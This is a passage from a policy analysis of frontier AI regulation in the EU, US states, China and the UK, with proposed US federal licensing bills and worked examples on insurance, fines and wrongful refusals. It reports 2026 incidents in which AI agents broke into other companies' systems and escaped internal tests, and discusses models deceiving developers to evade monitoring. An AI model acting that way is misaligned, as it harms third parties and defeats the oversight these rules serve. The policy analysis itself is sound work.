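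Trout thinks a single specialised insurer would reduce risk the most, whereas Hadfield and Clark want many private regulators. A single insurer would not need to relax its conditions to win business from a rival. But developers could not switch to another if it became slow or unreasonable, and if they owned it, they might agree to be lenient with one another.

Insurance also depends on liability. Hadfield and Freedman point out that insurers can't price AI risk until the law is clear about who pays for harm. Ball's legal protection would work against Trout's plan. If nobody could sue a certified developer when a criminal used its model for a cyberattack, the developer would have less reason to insure against such attacks, and a liability insurer would have less reason to demand precautions against them.

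### A disaster larger than the company

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster it could not pay for, and insurance may not fix this. Suppose a company has $40 billion in assets and a disaster would do $400 billion of damage. Extra safeguards costing $1 billion a year would cut the annual chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. They would prevent an average of $2 billion of damage a year (0.005 × $400 billion), so they are worth the cost to society. But the company can lose no more than its $40 billion, so the safeguards would reduce its own expected losses by only $200 million a year.

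Without insurance, the company can lose at most its $40 billion, so the safeguards save it just 0.005 × $40 billion, or $200 million, a year.

Now suppose the company buys insurance. The insurer can see whether the safeguards are in place and charges a premium equal to the loss it expects. A disaster would still use up the whole policy and all of the company's own assets. The table gives the company's annual savings from the safeguards, in billions of dollars.

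| Insurance cover | Lower premium | Lower expected loss of its own assets | Total saving | Worth spending $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | No |
| 160 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Breaks even |
| 360 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | Yes |

With these figures, premiums give the company enough reason to act only if the cover exceeds $160 billion, so a $10 billion policy would hardly change its decision. If the insurer can't tell whether the safeguards are in place, the premium is the same with or without them, and the company saves only $0.2 billion however much cover it buys. Insurers therefore face the same information asymmetry as regulators.

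A mutual would struggle to provide $160 billion of cover. Six other companies of the same size would have $240 billion between them, so a claim that size would take two-thirds of their assets. Government could promise to pay whatever the mutual couldn't, but Trout counts the expectation of a bailout among the reasons companies take too little care. Government could also forbid a developer to operate without $160 billion of cover. If no insurer would sell that much, the developer would have to stop, just as if an agency had refused it a licence, even though no public official had judged its model too dangerous.

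## Frontier AI rules in the EU, the US states, China and the UK

The European Union, China and three American states have passed binding rules that apply to frontier models. The rules differ widely in how much they let companies decide. EU law sets duties for every developer of the most capable models, and independent experts wrote a detailed code for meeting those duties. In California, each company mostly writes its own safety rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them.

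### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act regulates particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but a separate part covers general-purpose models. Companies that offer such a model in the EU must generally document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The EU AI Act sets heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". As defined on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, this risk comes from the abilities of the most capable models and could affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that threshold.

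The developer of such a model has four extra duties:

1. Evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards.
2. Assess and reduce the systemic risks.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them.
4. Protect the model against theft and cyberattack.

The article contains no specific test or score and no deadline in days, so two companies could reasonably disagree about whether a week of testing was enough.

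### Who wrote the code of practice

The code of practice fills in much of the missing detail. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, reports that 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. The experts went through three drafts and missed their original deadline of May 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began to apply.

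Thomas's complaint that the EU leaves technical standards to bodies full of industry staff applies less to the code than to the formal standards that may one day replace it. Companies could comment on drafts of the code, but independent experts decided what went in. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, still called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". She meant this as a reason for companies to sign, but a critic could quote her as evidence that industry had too much influence.

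The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but only the last concerns systemic risk. It requires a safety framework covering at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. Before release, the company must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and send a report explaining its judgment to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm.

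But the company still defines its own levels of risk and decides which to accept. The experts specified only the steps of that decision and the evidence the company needs. An official can question the level the company accepts, but the code contains no common number to compare it with.

### What a company gains by signing

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

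Meta announced that it would not sign, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) notes. The company argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The code's text, which Paul, Weiss quotes, describes the code as guidance that adds no new duties. Both positions are understandable, because when a law requires only that a company evaluate its model properly, any detailed list of tests may require more than a court would eventually have demanded.

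The code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are not. Meta's refusal doesn't exempt its models from the Act. The difference is in how a company proves that it has complied:

- A company that signs can point to the measures in the code. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), officials will then concentrate on whether it is following them.
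- A company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods satisfy the Act, and officials have to assess those methods from scratch.
- A company that opts out of one chapter loses the benefit for that chapter only, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. So xAI can rely on the code for safety but needs another way to prove that it meets the duties on copyright and transparency.

Signing the code doesn't give a company immunity. A signatory that ignores the code is in a worse position than one that follows it, and may also have broken the Act. The code is a stopgap until formal European standards exist. Following such a standard would create a legal presumption that the company had complied, which following the code does not. If the Commission fines a company, the Act requires it to take the company's commitments under the code into account.

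This arrangement gives companies a good reason to join without forcing them to. It also lets a company with an unusual model use different safeguards, as long as it can defend them. The weakness is that officials must judge that defence, which takes much the same expertise as writing the code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for failing to answer a request accurately.

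Compulsory access is the most important of these powers for the dispute over who should lead, because a developer that refused the AI Office access would be breaking the law, while Britain's AISI relies on developers to grant access voluntarily.

So far, though, the office prefers to talk. Its first step is a "technical compliance dialogue", in which officials and the company's staff discuss whether the company's measures are adequate. The office expects these discussions to continue and perhaps intensify. Wilson Sonsini thinks it is hard to predict how often the office will go further. Such talks suit a subject in which neither side is sure what a good test looks like, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they have changed anything.

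Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Frontier developers have already replaced most of those models, which limits the exception's effect.

In 2026, the EU postponed other parts of the Act through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the rules for high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate. The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

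### California's SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the legal publication Lawfare, he shared the bill's goal but considered it a blanket restriction that did not fit the pace of the technology. He then asked a group of researchers and policy experts for recommendations. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, used them to expand a different bill, SB 53, as he explained in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

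*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how they set danger thresholds, whether they use outside evaluators and how they manage risks from models that only their own staff use. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

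The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can't exceed $1 million per violation.

The legislature's findings support Gadinis's claim that governments copy companies. According to the findings, the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry "best practice", and the problem was inconsistent reporting. SB 53 made the frameworks compulsory but set no minimum level of safety.

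To see what that omission means, suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60 on a biology test (the scores here are invented). Its new model scores 65, and the safeguards aren't ready. If the company releases the model, it breaks its framework and therefore the law. But it can raise the threshold to 70 first, release the model, and publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days. The justification must not be misleading, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone. In Europe, the AI Office could still ask whether the company had reduced the risk, because the duty to reduce risk applies whatever the framework contains.

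*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the reasoning behind the law. It argues that companies should design safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, because they have most of the expertise, while government checks their claims. The evidence would then help legislators write better rules later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

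The "verify" part of California's "trust but verify" approach is much less developed than the "trust" part. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The state would have to rely on news reports, employee tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer and colleagues agree that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

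SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company. These employees are the most likely to know that a company skipped a test, so protecting them may be more useful than requiring another published document. The protection doesn't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill.

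### The attack that SB 53 missed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the incident that METR later investigated. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener regards the gap as a mistake. Many people had expected a frontier AI law to cover this kind of event.

Much of the problem comes from the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, meaning death, injury, or damage on the scale of a catastrophe (more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of property lost). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent can break into another company's computers without meeting any of these conditions.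 The California Legislature narrowed the definition deliberately, and its analysis of the bill lists, among the changes, limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

A near miss is often the most useful incident for a regulator to hear about, because it reveals a weakness before anyone gets hurt. With a 15-day deadline and a wider definition, OpenAI would have had to tell California about the Medicare breach by about the end of August. It first told the Australian government on 10 September.

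California has also acted through its attorney general, Rob Bonta. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) links the case to the Hugging Face attack.

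California's attorney general also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" in the suit (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). This old legal doctrine covers conduct that interferes with the safety or comfort of the community, so it doesn't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. The case supports the argument that general legal duties can outlast detailed ones. But, as is usual with lawsuits, the court will decide how carefully OpenAI should have tested its agents only long after the attack, and other developers must guess until then.

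### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, but she complained that it was not specific enough and had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

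The two laws now share whole paragraphs, but the differences mostly give New York's officials more power. California requires a company's framework to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. California lets a company choose its own reasonable schedule for reporting on internal use, but in New York a state office must agree to the schedule. New York also requires a company to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, so the company can't postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished.

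New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the state can add detail without a new statute. Large developers pay for the office that oversees them, and must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state. This is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement gives ownership and contact details and the office doesn't approve models.

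New York has not yet enforced the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November and that a week later the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit, for which hiring was under way. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that the oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September and that Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". That idea had helped to defeat California's bill two years earlier.

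Illinois has brought back another part of the vetoed bill by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law sets requirements for the auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and published reports. The audits are compulsory, unlike the verification that California's SB 813 will offer. They check whether a company complies with the law and its own framework, so they should make it harder for a company to break its commitments unnoticed, but they won't strengthen commitments that are weak to begin with.

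The law firm thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard, since a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for each state. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes signs of a consensus around published frameworks and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Federal law could still override the state laws.

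### China

China's main rules apply to AI services for the public, however much computation went into the model. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, these requirements work much like a licence, because a major chatbot can't open to the public without meeting them. The measures exempt research and internal use, including the kind of internal testing in which OpenAI's agents escaped.

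China's content rules prohibit material that could undermine the state or national unity, and require services to uphold "core socialist values". They also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) traces the differences between the EU, Chinese and US systems to their cultures, politics and economies. China's list clearly reflects its politics, and it shows that a rule can be strict and well enforced while protecting the government more than the public.

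China has also gone further than the EU or California in putting numbers into its standards. Under a 2024 technical standard written by a national cybersecurity committee, companies must put at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to a model and have people review the answers. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should decline. A company and an inspector can therefore run the same test and compare scores. But most of the 31 risks on the committee's list concern content, bias and people's rights, so a model could pass and still be good at breaking into computers.

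Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a noticeable mark and another in the file's metadata.

China may adopt broader rules. The Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026) that on 3 November the national planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for every stage of a system's life. Rules that cover every stage could close the gap for research and internal use, but the agency has not yet published such a law.

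### The United Kingdom

Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI. Its main instrument is AISI, which has a strong record of testing models but relies on developers to provide them voluntarily and has no power to stop their release. The EU's AI Office can compel access, but it has used its powers for only four months.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Countries would agree on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and using AI for public benefit. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated a British AI bill should wait for these principles, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September.

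A compact could help with the problem of companies racing against rivals in less strict countries. It could also end up like the Seoul commitments, which had sensible content but no penalties. The government has not explained who would check that countries or companies complied.

### The rules side by side

| Place | Trigger | Duty | Checker | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
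| EU | General-purpose model with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | AI Office, with power to demand access | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 for models released since August 2025 |
| California | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General investigates | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
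| New York | Same as California | Similar to California, but with reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Registration open; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Private auditors, the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Same as New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
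| China | Generative AI service for the public; registration if it could influence opinion | Security assessment, registration, content limits, labels | Cyberspace Administration of China | Warnings, suspension of the service, penalties under other laws | In force; broader legislation promised |
| UK | None | None specific to frontier AI | AISI, if the developer agrees | None | No bill; Manchester Compact proposed |

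### Whether the fines are large enough

A fine deters a company from breaking a rule only if the expected fine exceeds the gain from breaking it. If G is the gain, F the fine and p the chance that the authorities detect the breach and impose the fine, the condition is p × F > G.

Anthropic took in $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, California's maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue.

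Suppose a company of that size could release a model four weeks early by skipping a test its framework requires, and the new model would raise revenue by 5% during those weeks. The company would gain $260 million in revenue (4 weeks × $1.3 billion a week × 5%).

In California, the fine for a single violation could not deter the company even if the Attorney General were certain to catch it. To deter it, a court would have to find 260 violations and impose the maximum fine for each. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, which would have reduced the number to 26. In New York, it would take 88 violations, with a fine of $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the rest.

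The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, but the Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so the fine lags well behind the growth of a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that rate for the full year, its revenue would have been $5.6 billion and the maximum fine $168 million. That would also be less than the $260 million gain, even if the AI Office found every breach.

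A fine based on 2026 revenue would be much larger. The growth rates in Fortune's report imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first three quarters. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine $1.5 billion. The company would then lose by cheating if its chance of paying the full fine were above about 17%.

These sums leave out some costs of getting caught. The AI Office can have a model withdrawn, which could cost the company more than the fine, and customers might leave. A company that publishes a framework and then ignores it also gives evidence to anyone who sues it for misleading the public. But authorities rarely impose the maximum, and a company can spend years appealing.

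Higher fines can make up for weak detection only to a point. If the authorities caught one breach in 100, the fine would have to exceed $26 billion to outweigh a $260 million gain. That is more than half of the company's revenue for the year. If inspectors with access to the company's test records caught half of all breaches, the fine would only have to exceed $520 million.

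## Proposed federal regulators and release licences in the United States

The state laws leave each company to decide when its model is safe enough to release. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would let the federal government overrule that decision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block a dangerous one. None is law, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if Congress doesn't pass them by early January.

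### The FRONTIER Act in July

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page draft they had released in June, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless the sponsors narrowed its effect on state law.

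The July bill has three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table. The dollar amounts cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
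| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the regulator |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Keep a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) for continuous assessment |

The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to the Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a close reading of the bill.

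The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, the IVO must report at least every six months and send its findings to the company and the regulator at the same time. The company then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations. It can be fined up to $1 million a day if it refuses access or fails to answer. The bill is less clear about what happens if the company answers by rejecting the recommendations, because it leaves later regulations to decide when corrective action is compulsory.

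The IVO's benchmark is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $30 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Ten such models would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one disaster (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The benchmark also ignores who gains and who loses, although much of the risk would fall on people other than the customers who enjoy many of the benefits. An IVO that estimates the benefits generously could also justify releasing almost any model, however dangerous.

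### Emergency orders and incident reports

The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it doesn't require permission before release. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, as in California's SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The Secretary could therefore stop a model for up to 135 days before needing a fresh finding. The company could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

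Anthropic had no such procedure in June, when the Commerce Department restricted Fable without giving details of its concern. Emergency orders would also become the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. An administration might still try to use export controls by citing a different reason.

The bill's reporting duty is wider than the emergency power. A "critical safety incident" includes losing control of a model, even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Medicare breach within three days of discovering it, instead of waiting almost four weeks. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and the Canary Institute wants the sponsors to specify that it includes any escape from a test environment. The institute also criticises the bill for giving the regulator no power to demand documents and for dropping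 the June draft's whistleblower protections.

### One national standard, and the revised bill

Obernolte and Trahan presented the July bill as a way to give developers one set of rules. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, contrasted it with a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, states could still protect children and regulate how people use AI, but they could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports.

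The Foundation for American Innovation, which praised the bill, describes it as taking precedence over "new" state laws, which leaves some doubt about whether it would also override existing ones. Trahan's summary, however, lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the clause is aimed at. The Canary Institute warns that if a court struck down the federal transparency duties, the ban on state duties could survive, leaving developers with neither federal nor state duties.

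Congress was still considering an override of state law in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state law, impose a duty of care on AI companies and create a power to block models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, by contrast, leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of an override from all three current proposals a remarkable political shift. Its absence may have reduced support for Trahan's bill, because Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

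The revised bill still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards, so the companies would continue to make most decisions about what counts as safe.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise the administration's current practice of clearing models case by case. IVOs would do the evaluations, as under FRONTIER. In September, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and argued that only legislation could require every company to have them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

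The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. A model would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could stop its release.

SAFE also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This would suit a case like the Medicare breach, because a victim would not have to show that the company had ignored a particular state's reporting rule. Like other liability rules, this one would work less well in a disaster that cost more than the company could pay.

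The draft's most unusual power would let CAISI limit the speed of AI development. CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit their development inputs. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs, such as computing power, would be easier to check in advance, because a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. But better training methods can make models more capable without more computing power, so a company might stay within such a limit and still advance quickly.

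| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Mostly the company; the July text adds minimum contents for its framework | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Government |
| Who tests | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Power to block | Yes; by emergency order in the July text | Yes, by refusing approval before release | Yes, by refusing release or by emergency order |
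| Liability for harm | No new liability for developers in the July text, which shields IVOs from most lawsuits | None reported | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against others |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force; the July text restricted them | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Start date | One year after enactment for frameworks and audits in the July text; later for IVOs | Not reported | Almost at once for emergency orders; 18 months for most other measures |

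### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for federal oversight in June 2026. Anthropic's is closer to a licence, because the new agency it proposes could block a release, whereas OpenAI left open whether CAISI could. According to CSIS, OpenAI had openly argued for licensing powerful models around the time of the first global AI safety summit in 2023.

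The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a blueprint similar to OpenAI's proposal. Developers would have to submit models for testing, but the government could not block a release, and a company could release its model if the tester missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every release. The blueprint relies on liability for severe harm to give companies a reason to act on bad results, but states this as a single principle, without the details a court would need.

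The institute also questions the plan to build a new industry of private assessors. It thinks government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. That supports SAFE's use of government evaluators over the private assessors in FRONTIER and MONITOR, provided the government can hire the evaluators.

Amodei has called for an agency like the FAA, which has licensing powers. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's own employees to certify the 737 MAX, and to avoid the same mistake, an AI agency would need its own staff to examine models. It would also have to work much faster, since an aircraft design stays in service for decades and a frontier model for months.

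### How a release licence would work

Licensing systems differ, but one for frontier models would need roughly these steps:

1. The developer tells the agency that a model needs a licence and submits its own test results.
2. Evaluators get the model, including a version with its safeguards off, and test what it can do.
3. They then try to break the safeguards that the company plans to use.
4. The agency compares the results with a published standard. It approves the model, approves it with conditions, or refuses and gives reasons.
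5. The company can fix the problem and reapply, or appeal.
6. After release, the agency can suspend the licence if new evidence appears. A major change to the model requires a new review.

The law also has to settle what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Automatic approval would give companies a reason to apply when the evaluators are busiest, while automatic refusal could let a shortage of evaluators hold up every developer, including the most careful. One compromise would allow a limited release after the deadline, perhaps to vetted cyber defenders, while the agency finished its work.

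### Wrong refusals and delay

The effect of release licences depends heavily on the quality and speed of the tests. In an invented example, companies submit 200 models over several years, of which 10 are dangerous. The tests catch 90% of the dangerous models but also fail 10% of the safe ones.

| | Refused | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous models | 9 | 1 |
| 190 safe models | 19 | 171 |

The agency refuses 28 models, and 19 of those refusals are mistakes. This happens with a fairly accurate test because most models are safe.

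Suppose each wrong refusal costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits, and each month of delay costs $100 million per released model. The 19 wrong refusals then cost $19 billion, and a one-month review of the 172 released models costs $17.2 billion. The licence therefore costs about $36 billion and stops nine dangerous models, or about $4 billion for each one. If the review takes three months, that rises to almost $8 billion.

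Whether a licence is worth that cost depends on what "dangerous" means. A model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion, so the licence is worthwhile even with the slower review. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected cost is $1 billion, and the licence does more harm than good even with the faster review. This is a reason to license only models that could cause very large disasters, and to pay for enough evaluators to review them quickly.

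A second test for refused models, if it were independent of the first and equally accurate, would cut the wrong refusals from 19 to about two but let through roughly one additional dangerous model. Officials may prefer not to offer it, because the public would blame them for approving a model that caused a disaster, while few people would hear about a wrongly refused useful model.

### Models used only inside the company

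A licence for public release would not cover some of the worst incidents of 2026, which happened while companies were testing their own models. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed four cases of Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

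A release licence could make the problem worse. A company waiting for approval would earn nothing from customers for the model, but it could use the model internally to write software and help build the next one. The most capable models would then spend longer in internal use, when outsiders know least about them.

The July FRONTIER text partly addresses this. IVOs must assess the risks of internal use, large developers must normally send the regulator a summary of those risks every three months, and the Secretary can suspend internal use in an emergency. SAFE would go further by testing a model before the company's staff could deploy it. But testing a model requires running it, and a badly isolated test can itself cause harm. Evaluators working inside the company could inspect the test environment beforehand, which may prevent more of these incidents than deciding whether to approve the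 model.

### The 18-month wait

Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in March 2027, companies would have until September 2028 to comply. By then, models could finish cyber tasks about five times as long as those they could finish when the law passed, at the slower growth rate AISI has estimated for cyber ability, or about 14 times as long at the faster rate.

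The other proposals have the same problem. Under the July FRONTIER text, the regulator has 180 days to write rules for licensing IVOs. The largest developers must then hire an IVO within a year of the first one being ready for work. Even if an IVO were ready the day the rules came out, the process could also take 18 months.

Some delay is reasonable, because an agency that refuses models before it has a sound standard will make more mistakes, but testing could start before refusals. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill that gave the Energy Department 90 days to begin evaluating models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. CAISI already tests models with companies' consent, so a law could make this testing compulsory at once and add the licence later. In the meantime, SAFE's emergency orders would let the Commerce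 Secretary act on a serious danger, although without compulsory tests the Secretary might not learn of it in time.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

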